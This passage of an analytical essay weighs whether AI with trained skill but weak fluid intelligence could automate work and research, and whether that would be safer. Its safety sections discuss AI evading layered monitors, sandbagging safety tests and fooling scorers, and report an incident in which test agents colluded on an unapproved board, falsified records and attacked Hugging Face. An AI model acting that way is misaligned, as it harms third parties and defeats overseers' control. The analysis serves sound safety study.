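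Poor checking seems to have caused many of the failures. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't tell whether their work was right, especially when checking it required looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. Adding the critic improved results, and the Center for AI Safety says agents are too optimistic about their work without it. In one of the 2026 projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

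AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with human ratings of older models' work. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects (about 43), while people accepted only 6.25 percent (15). At least 28 of the 43 projects were therefore unacceptable, and a company that relied on this judge would have sent them to clients.

*GDPval* also reports that models do better when a task includes more context. When experts preferred the professional's work to a model's, the most common reason was that the model had not followed all the instructions. This failure is different from being unable to devise a method, although a model may have to reason well to work out what a vague instruction means.

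METR examined several of these difficulties together in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), scoring software and research tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether mistakes are irreversible, whether conditions change during the task and whether the agent has to look for information. A novel situation is only one of the 16. Each additional kind lowered models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what task length predicted. But models improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones, so messiness did not seem to be a fixed barrier.

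No task in METR's study had more than half of the 16 kinds of messiness, and much real work could be messier. The study also used models that are now well over a year old. It still helps with this dispute because it shows how easily people could mistake an ordinary difficulty for novelty. For example, a worker who joins a disorganized project may say it is unlike anything she has seen, when she just needs a list of the current files.

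Epoch's tests provide a better example of a failure in reasoning. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A person with good fluid intelligence would probably have wondered why so many answers were missing, but so would a person trained to check for empty results. It is therefore hard to tell from this one mistake whether Astra lacked fluid intelligence or that kind of training.

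### From better tools to more output

Only some of the help AI gives companies reaches their customers. In a 2026 study of software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can explain a gap of this size even if none of the remaining work is novel. If coding made up about 36 percent of the original work, writing code 2.8 times as fast and doing everything else at the old speed would raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the work could include testing, agreeing on what to build and waiting for approval. Some of it may require solving unfamiliar problems, but we can't tell how much from the study's totals. Demand may be another limit, as the downloads suggest that customers may not want 30 percent more software.

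Adoption is also slow. The share of US companies that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August 2026. At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half. The survey counts every company that uses AI equally, whether it uses AI for one report or has automated its accounts.

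Individuals have adopted AI faster than employers have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but her employer may need months to connect it to the accounts and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This fits the idea that clients take on bigger projects when parts of the work get cheaper, but they may instead be using AI for projects that were already large. Both companies benefit from the first explanation.

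### Whether puzzle scores and paid work rose together

Scores on tests of fluid intelligence have risen much faster than companies' use of AI. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's original test, requires solvers to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. If weak fluid intelligence were the main obstacle to paid work, progress on these tests should bring large gains at work too.

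| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 48% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |

The harness, the software around a model, determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can remember from earlier steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, uses its standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with it, but 99.9 percent with another harness that had memory features designed by OpenAI. Much of a model's apparent ability to learn a new environment can therefore depend on its harness.

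Performance on paid work also improved, but more slowly than performance on ARC-AGI-2. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, rose about 600-fold in 16 months on ARC-AGI-2. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose about sevenfold in nine months, which would be about 34-fold over 16 months at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because scores rise fastest on tests whose problems are all about equally hard. A model that becomes good enough for one ARC puzzle may be good enough for most of them, whereas a logo and a set of architectural drawings require very different skills.

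Models became far better at unfamiliar puzzles but still failed most freelance projects, often because they produced unusable files or did not check their work. An advocate of trained skill could argue that fluid intelligence was therefore not the main thing missing, and that developers can supply what is missing by training models to use design software and inspect their own work.

A skeptic could reply that the puzzle scores exaggerate how much fluid intelligence improved. Developers can make thousands of practice puzzles that resemble ARC, which would make it a test of crystallized skill. Some evidence supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 77 percent of ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026 but scored only 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out, so its ability did not carry over to the new format. If models' general ability to handle new problems had improved only modestly, one would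 expect slow progress on freelance projects.

Fluid intelligence could also have contributed to the gains on paid work. An agent that can learn the rules of a strange game may find it easier to work out an unfamiliar program or notice that a client's measurements don't fit. The sixfold rise in the automation rate is large enough that fluid intelligence could explain part of it.

General progress makes these explanations hard to separate. Between 2025 and 2026, models got better at many things at once, and developers gave them more time and better tools. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based job tasks, and found that AI mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks instead of jumping ahead on a few. When nearly all scores are rising, two of them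 will rise together even if neither ability helps the other.

Developers also train models directly for office work, so higher scores on work tasks do not necessarily come from better reasoning. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates professionals use for slides and spreadsheets. Slow adoption can explain why companies' output has changed little, but not why agents fail on the Remote Labor Index, where every agent gets the work immediately.

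Comparing different models from the same month avoids some of these problems. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and Fable 5.1 scored 90 percent. Astra also scored higher on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, by 41.4 percent to 31.4 percent. But Fable 5.1 led by 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which tests work with business documents, and the two models tied on Epoch's tasks. These results give no sign that the model that is better at puzzles is generally better at work, but they cannot settle the question because the two models' puzzle scores are so similar.

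The best models cannot yet be compared more widely. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5, which leads that leaderboard, had no verified ARC scores at release because the ARC Prize Foundation would not let Anthropic retain the foundation's secret test questions, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains.

Users' complaints about newer models also suggest that a model can solve hard problems without being good at useful work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what its user wants. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it fits cases like the half-paid invoice, where the hard part is knowing what the company has agreed to.

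The tests of paid work are a poor sample of the problems that matter most to the skeptic. Every project in the Remote Labor Index has already been completed by a freelancer and comes with a brief that contains enough information to do the work. This excludes projects that no freelancer could complete, as well as work such as a manager deciding what the company should do next. An agent could therefore score 100 percent without facing a problem that nobody had solved before.

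## Whether economic transformation depends on automating research

When AI takes over existing work, output rises, but the rise stops once AI has taken over everything it can do. If AI doubled an economy's output in ten years, growth would average about 7 percent a year. To keep growing that fast afterwards, the economy would need many more machines or better production methods, and better methods come partly from research. People often name research as the work that most needs fluid intelligence, because researchers look for things nobody knows yet. A skeptic could therefore concede that trained skill is enough for most jobs and still doubt that it can produce lasting rapid growth.

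### How ideas lead to more ideas

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*, a formula for how many new ideas a given research effort yields. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a version that Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of existing ideas. λ measures how much extra researchers add, which is less if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent 1 − β measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Existing ideas can help researchers as tools, but they can also make the search harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. If the exponent is 0.4, doubling the stock of ideas raises the number of new ones by about 32 percent, so the stock's growth rate falls by a third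 unless more researchers join. Economists have found exponents well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

AI research has a second route, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The feedback is self-sustaining if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent through both routes combined, without additional researchers or computing power. If the first route contributes 0.4 percent and the second 0.5 percent, the total is 0.9 percent, and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls by about 7 percent each time efficiency doubles. If the second route contributes 0.7 percent instead, the total is 1.1 percent, and the growth rate rises by about 7 percent with each doubling.

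Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that an improvement in AI takes time to make research more productive, so even a strong feedback loop can be slow.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback becomes self-sustaining if each point makes AI research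 at least 15 percent more productive, which over 16 points would have made it more than nine times as productive.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high for the whole period, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit. But it is an average, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones.

### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who now work at Mechanize, think research is the wrong place to look for most of AI's effect on the economy. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which appeared in 2025, they estimate how much research and development contributed to growth in US output per hour worked between 1988 and 2022:

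| Part of growth | Percentage points per year |
| --- | --- |
| All growth in output per hour | 1.9 |
| Growth in total factor productivity, the part that more capital and labor don't explain | 0.8 |
| Growth from private and public research together | 0.4 |
| Growth from private research alone | 0.2 |

Research therefore accounted for about a fifth of the growth. Additional equipment accounted for about half, and much of the rest came from better management, learning through practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 10 percent more labor of all kinds would raise output by about 6 percent, roughly five times as much as 10 percent more research would. They expect AI companies to earn most of their money from ordinary work, and they expect growth to become perhaps ten times faster as the larger economy reinvests its output.

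They doubt that AI will automate research first. Of 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that only 6 could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over many more routine jobs. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu predict an economy that doubles every year or two without an explosion in AI's intelligence.

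The estimate of one fifth probably understates the importance of ideas. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made it worth buying. In the standard growth model, if labor has the weight Erdil and Barnett give it, 0.4 percentage points of technical progress add about 0.67 points to growth in output per hour once investment has caught up. Research would then account for about 35 percent of the growth. The estimates also describe modest changes in spending, so they may be a poor guide to an economy with a hundred times as many researchers, most of them software.

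Critics also give several reasons why AI research in particular could be automated early. AI researchers earn high salaries, work mostly on computers and face little regulation. Unlike surgeons, they can tolerate many failed attempts as long as a few succeed. AI companies know this work better than any other and have records of it to train on. Erdil and Barnett respond to the general worry about runaway research by arguing that AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. They calculate that if ideas can replace experiments only as easily as machines replace workers in American manufacturing, an acceleration from better software alone would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

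Their position helps the advocate of trained skill because it offers a route to rapid growth that doesn't depend on research laboratories. But growth without formal research can still require new ideas. When a shift supervisor halves the time a machine stands idle, statisticians may record it as better management. The growth figures don't show whether she copied a method from another factory, which a trained model could also do, or solved a problem nobody had solved before.

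### Fast engineering with human ideas

In a scenario between AI that only helps with research and AI that does all of it, AI writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results, while people choose the questions and supply the ideas that AI can't. Anthropic has described something similar. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more while people still set the direction, and it says that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck for its own staff.

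The advocate in the online exchange expected this scenario to transform science by freeing brilliant researchers from routine work. A researcher who spends four days a week on code and experiments and one on ideas could then spend all five on ideas.

But she may not have five times as many good ideas. Some ideas come from noticing an odd result during routine work, and she may see fewer of them if an agent does that work. The skeptic doubted that progress would even double.

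Cheap experiments could also help by replacing insight with trial and error. Suppose that one in 50 plausible changes to a training method works. A team that can test 50 a year finds one improvement, and a team with agents that can test 5,000 finds 100, if it has enough computing power and enough plausible changes to try. The advocate believes that much AI research already consists of listing obvious next steps and trying them. Trying more of them could produce rapid progress with very little fluid intelligence, until no obvious steps are left.

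Possible improvements could run out quickly, because some parts of AI development have a natural limit, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If software already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, no idea can more than double its efficiency. They expect "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up the parts of research whose results are easy to check, and progress then slows when the other parts begin to limit it.

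### What AI companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from 0 to 5.

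Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic calls "leading". At level 5, it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at level 3 or higher, though none was at level 5.

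A company could reach level 4 on every task while people still supplied every research idea, because the scale doesn't include finding the problem until level 5. The index is good evidence that AI carries out known kinds of work faster, but little evidence about whether it produces new ideas. It also relies on Claude to rate itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method.

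Anthropic's claims about speed are more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly, but had not yet doubled its speed. Even that judgment is hard to verify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, warns that staff surveys on this subject are difficult to calibrate. METR also criticizes that report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI can do all of it.

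OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

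OpenAI's other figures fit the middle scenario. People set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, though this may understate its importance, since someone can choose the year's most valuable experiment in one sentence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 programming sessions, people likewise typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it.

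Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a sensible next step in a project is part of what researchers call taste, and the result suggests that developers can train at least some of it. Choosing a next step is still easier, however, than deciding that the whole project rests on a mistake.

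### Agents with an open research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that some of the team had written with other researchers and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyzes tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then judged the results as they would a conference submission.

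The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The human researchers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, so a lack of initial ideas does not explain the agents' failure. The agents abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

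Several of these faults look fixable with training. A developer could reward agents for using the time they are given and for running larger tests before dropping a hypothesis. The AI reviewers also found many of the flaws the human experts found, so the AI judgments might serve as a training signal. However, Kirgis and colleagues warn that the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and a reviewer that rejects everything would look just as accurate on two bad papers.

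Failing to change course after repeated criticism is closer to a lack of fluid intelligence, since there is no known procedure for deciding what to try next. The researchers disagreed about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions.

The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favored their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so a fault in the first setup is less likely to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

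Agents do much better when a research task has a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published studies in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. These results show skill at repeating or refining known methods. But Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research and how much on raising such scores. If it depends mostly on raising scores, agents that write bad papers could still speed up AI progress a great deal.

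Mathematics falls between the two kinds of task. A computer can check a formal proof, but the solver has no score to guide the choice of approach. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progressing slowly in messier fields. A checked proof would establish that the result is true, but the AI might have found it by applying standard techniques to a problem few people had attempted. Mathematicians would have better evidence that the AI had found a new idea if they could use its method to solve other problems they had been unable to solve.

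### Research skill before fluid intelligence

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who disagreed with Patel about learning on the job, thinks AI could automate AI research before its fluid intelligence matches people's. He agrees that current models make up for weak fluid intelligence with very broad knowledge and methods specific to each field. But he expects heavy training on research tasks to let future models do the whole job while they remain worse than people at adapting to unfamiliar work in general. He has given even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within about six years, and even odds that it will match top experts' fluid intelligence within about nine.

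He thinks the automated researchers would then work out how to build the missing ability. A skeptic objected that this seems circular. If the systems rely mainly on crystallized skill, it is unclear why they would invent something that human researchers have not, despite their fluid intelligence.

Greenblatt answers that the discovery may not need a radically new idea, because a very large amount of research along current lines might be enough. He adds that systems able to automate AI research would already have some fluid intelligence, perhaps comparable to that of a somewhat weaker human scientist over a few months of work. Only about a quarter of his confidence depends on automated researchers making the discovery. The rest comes from extrapolating current progress in both research automation and fluid intelligence.

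Cunningham and colleagues write that this plan could fail if AI got rapidly better at improving algorithms for tasks with clear scores but didn't produce the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. They write that it could succeed if a system optimizing only for benchmark scores happened to discover a way to learn from far fewer examples. In that case, trained skill would have been enough to start the transformation, and fluid intelligence would have arrived partway through it.

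## Whether automation without fluid intelligence would be safer

If trained skill is enough for most paid work, AI could transform the economy while remaining weak at unfamiliar problems. Some people who worry about AI consider this good news. They fear a system that pursues its own goals and outwits the people in charge of it, and they doubt that one could do this without good general reasoning. They also expect its abilities to follow its training data and so be easier to predict. Progress would be slower, and people would still make the decisions that have no precedent.

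### Drexler's economy of AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a bridge, rather than as one powerful agent that improves itself. He called this collection *Comprehensive AI Services*. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do any task.

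Drexler argues that learning and competence can be separated. He does not assume that AI would be bad at unfamiliar problems. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because she performs well. The two go together in people, but a developer can train a model, freeze it and release it, so that the adapting takes place in the development process and the released model works without learning anything more.

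He expects a frozen system to be more predictable than one that keeps changing. Developers could also test each component separately and use competing systems to criticize its work. He thinks pressure to be efficient would make a system less likely to do anything outside its task, since that wastes resources.

But Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and dangerous agents. He warns that good AI services would make such agents easier to build, and that criminals could use the services too. In a review four years later, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that language models had made these risks "more concrete and urgent". He had envisioned specialized systems, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, so general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good reason to build powerful ones,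 but expected people to build them anyway. He thought the main threat would come from people who use AI recklessly or maliciously.

Agents that keep notes also weaken the separation between learning and competence. An accounts agent that rereads its own lessons from the past six months before paying an invoice may behave differently from the system its developer tested, even though the underlying model is the same.

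### Whether such a system could deceive its overseers

To hide something for long, an AI system would have to anticipate what its overseers check, keep its story consistent and adjust when the checks change. Suppose an insurer has four independent ways to catch a dishonest AI claims agent. The insurer reads the agent's written reasoning, has a second model review the payments, sends adjusters to a random sample of houses and mixes in realistic test claims. An agent with a 95 percent chance of getting past each check would get past all four 81 percent of the time. If the checks were unfamiliar and that chance fell to 60 percent, the agent would get past all four only 13 percent of the time.

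A model might also deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developer underestimates it. To do this, it has to recognize the test and work out which answers would look harmless. If it needs to write out its reasoning to do that, a monitor can read the plan.

However, models can learn to deceive through training. They learn from text that contains many lies, frauds and excuses, and reinforcement learning can make a model that gets a high score by fooling the scoring software more likely to do so again. Weak fluid intelligence therefore helps overseers mainly when their checks are new to the system. An insurer that uses the same four checks as every other insurer may lose this advantage once models have practiced against those checks.

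A system can also do harm without deceiving anyone. For example, hospital software that has learned to keep beds full because empty beds cost money might go on filling them with routine patients in the first week of an epidemic, and nothing in its reasoning would look dishonest. A system that is bad at unfamiliar problems may be less able to plot cleverly but more likely to make this kind of mistake.

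### Whether developers could foresee its abilities

If a model is good only at what it has practiced, its developer can predict its abilities from its training. Governments could also get some warning if progress in each field depends on data from that field, because a company would have to collect a lot of data before its AI became dangerous there.

Such predictions would be rough, because skill can carry over in ways few people would guess, as it did from the box-pushing puzzle to the simulated laboratory. Developers also do not know everything their training teaches. They choose the tasks and the scoring, but the model may learn any behavior that raises the score, including behavior they never intended.

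### Whether people would have more time and keep control

Slower progress would give researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to write rules. How much this helps depends on what slows down. If Liang is right that AI speeds up the use of existing knowledge more than new research, it may speed up AI engineering more than the search for new safety ideas.

Suppose that AI makes engineering four times as fast and research on new safety ideas one and a half times as fast. A safety problem that used to take two years to solve would then take 16 months, but in that time engineers would do work that used to take more than five years. The gap would be smaller for safety work that is itself engineering, such as testing models and monitoring agents.

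Drexler gives a reason to expect that people would keep the most important decisions. Missile defense and fast financial trading require faster reactions than people have, but strategy usually leaves time to think. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and senior people would want to choose among them. He adds that someone under time pressure could look through the options and choose by intuition.

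That last suggestion shows how control could become nominal. A manager who picks from a list in ten seconds has little influence over what is on it. She also can't decide the unusual cases that an AI system doesn't recognize and so never sends her.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and it ran the agents with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

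In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI help. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

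Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

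#### Trained skill or adaptation

OpenAI's account offers some evidence that the agents used skills learned in training. In one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI also believes that the unapproved communication grew out of training in which agents could work together. There is also plenty of practice data for hacking and programming.

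Other behavior looks more like adaptation. The agents divided up the work, followed coordinators and developed signals for waiting and stopping. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased an earlier message board, agents soon set up a new one. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident. If fluid intelligence is the improvement a system gets from thinking longer, this is a sign of it.

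The number of agents makes it harder to judge how adaptable each one was. If each agent has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a useful trick in a day, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is 99.8 percent, and the trick then spreads to all of them through a message board. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A large group can therefore adapt to a new situation even if each member adapts poorly.

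The false belief about scoring, which hundreds of agents acted on for days, may not have been a failure of fluid intelligence, because a clever person might have made the same mistake. The agents had read the published paper on the test, which described such a check, and they had no easy way to find out that OpenAI had left it out.

The agents most plausibly extended trained habits to a situation that was new to them. This reading relies on OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how those habits arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether training reinforced such misbehavior and whether it emerged unexpectedly.

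#### What the incident means for the safety argument

The agents were not very good at hiding what they did from people. Many were interested in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified parts. But whenever agents explained why, their aim was to fool the scoring software, and they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI says that the monitors it now uses to read agents' reasoning, which were not running during the test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This fits the claim that overseers can catch such systems if they monitor them.

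The incident is stronger evidence against the claim that developers can foresee what a model will do. OpenAI found the rise in cheating and unapproved communication in its training records afterwards. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. People had to decide what to do about agents that start talking to one another, which was a new problem, and they took weeks to see its importance.

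The agents also made decisions that a person should have made. Some recognized that attacking another company was outside their task. One paused for this reason, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

Two of Drexler's expectations did not hold here. He thought the pressure to be efficient would discourage work outside the task, but training had rewarded some of it. He also thought developers could easily keep AI systems from conspiring if the systems were varied, had different roles and had no memory of past dealings. OpenAI's agents did not meet these conditions, since one model drove most of the attack. But his review treats communication and lasting memory as optional features, and these agents acquired both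 without permission.

Ordinary precautions seem to have mattered more than any limit on the agents' intelligence. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says it might be the last one.

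### A sudden jump to better learners

AI with weak fluid intelligence may be safe only until someone finds a way to strengthen it. If current models need huge amounts of data to learn each new skill, companies have a strong reason to look for a method that needs less. The AI researcher Yann LeCun is already working on alternatives to language models. A breakthrough could arrive after companies have spent years building data centers for less efficient methods.

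Suppose a company's data centers need 100 days to train its best model. If a new method achieves the same result with a hundredth of the computing, the company could match that model in a day and go far beyond it by training for the full 100 days. AI safety researchers call this spare capacity an *overhang*. If progress had been faster and steadier, people might have encountered the improvements one at a time and learned from each.

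Safety methods could also stop working. Much current research studies language models, on the assumption that later systems will resemble them. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would be useless for a system that does not reason in words. Google DeepMind's safety plan is based on the assumption that general AI abilities will not jump suddenly, which would be false in this scenario. An efficient learning method might also be easier to steal than a large model, since the main idea could fit on a few pages.

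This argument is plausible, but it requires the improvement to be large and sudden. Researchers usually try new methods on small models, and a company might spend months making a method work at full size, which would give others some warning. Drexler also expects people to have strong AI services by then to advise them and protect their computers. If trained skill automates AI research first, as Greenblatt expects, the jump could come quickly without a long period of slow progress beforehand.

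### Misuse and shared mistakes

Many crimes require no new ideas. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 convincing letters a day and one in 500 brings in $2,000, so she makes an average of $80 a day. If software writes 20,000 letters of the same quality a day, she makes $80,000 a day without improving her method. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

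Defenders can at least prepare for known methods. A bank that has seen one version of a fake letter can train its software to block similar ones. But small firms and private individuals may never install such software.

Widely used AI systems could also make the same mistake at the same time. If 1,000 insurers must apply a new rule and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading it, about ten will get it wrong if their adjusters work independently. If they all use the same model, there is a 99 percent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of errors is the same, but if the shared model misreads the rule, no insurer is left to process claims correctly while the others fix the problem.

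Weak fluid intelligence increases this danger, because the systems are most likely to fail when conditions change, and conditions often change for everyone at once. Waymo's cars showed a mild version of this problem when a power failure caused many of them to send requests for help at the same time. Using models from different developers would reduce the risk only if the models failed under different conditions.

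### What happens to ordinary people's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could also weaken people's control over society without outwitting anyone. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does most of this work, strikes and resignations lose their force, and leaders have less reason to care what people want.

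They compare this to countries that get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Many of their governments treat their citizens badly. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy with strong institutions before it found oil.

One objection is that people would still vote and own property, so they could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections affect one another. Companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes such a tax harder to pass. They describe how people could lose influence but do not estimate how likely this is.

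The process requires only that AI can do most familiar work. People would keep their bargaining power if many of them could do the remaining novel work, because the economy would still need them. If only a few specialists could do it, those specialists might become very rich while everyone else lost influence. Whether displaced workers can move to novel tasks therefore matters for politics as well as growth.

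But AI with strong fluid intelligence would make this problem worse, because it could take over the novel work too. It would also make most misuse worse. These two arguments show that automation based on trained skill could be dangerous, but not that it would be more dangerous than automation with strong fluid intelligence. The arguments about sudden jumps and shared mistakes do give a reason to think it would be, because weak fluid intelligence is part of what causes those dangers.

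### What would change each side's mind

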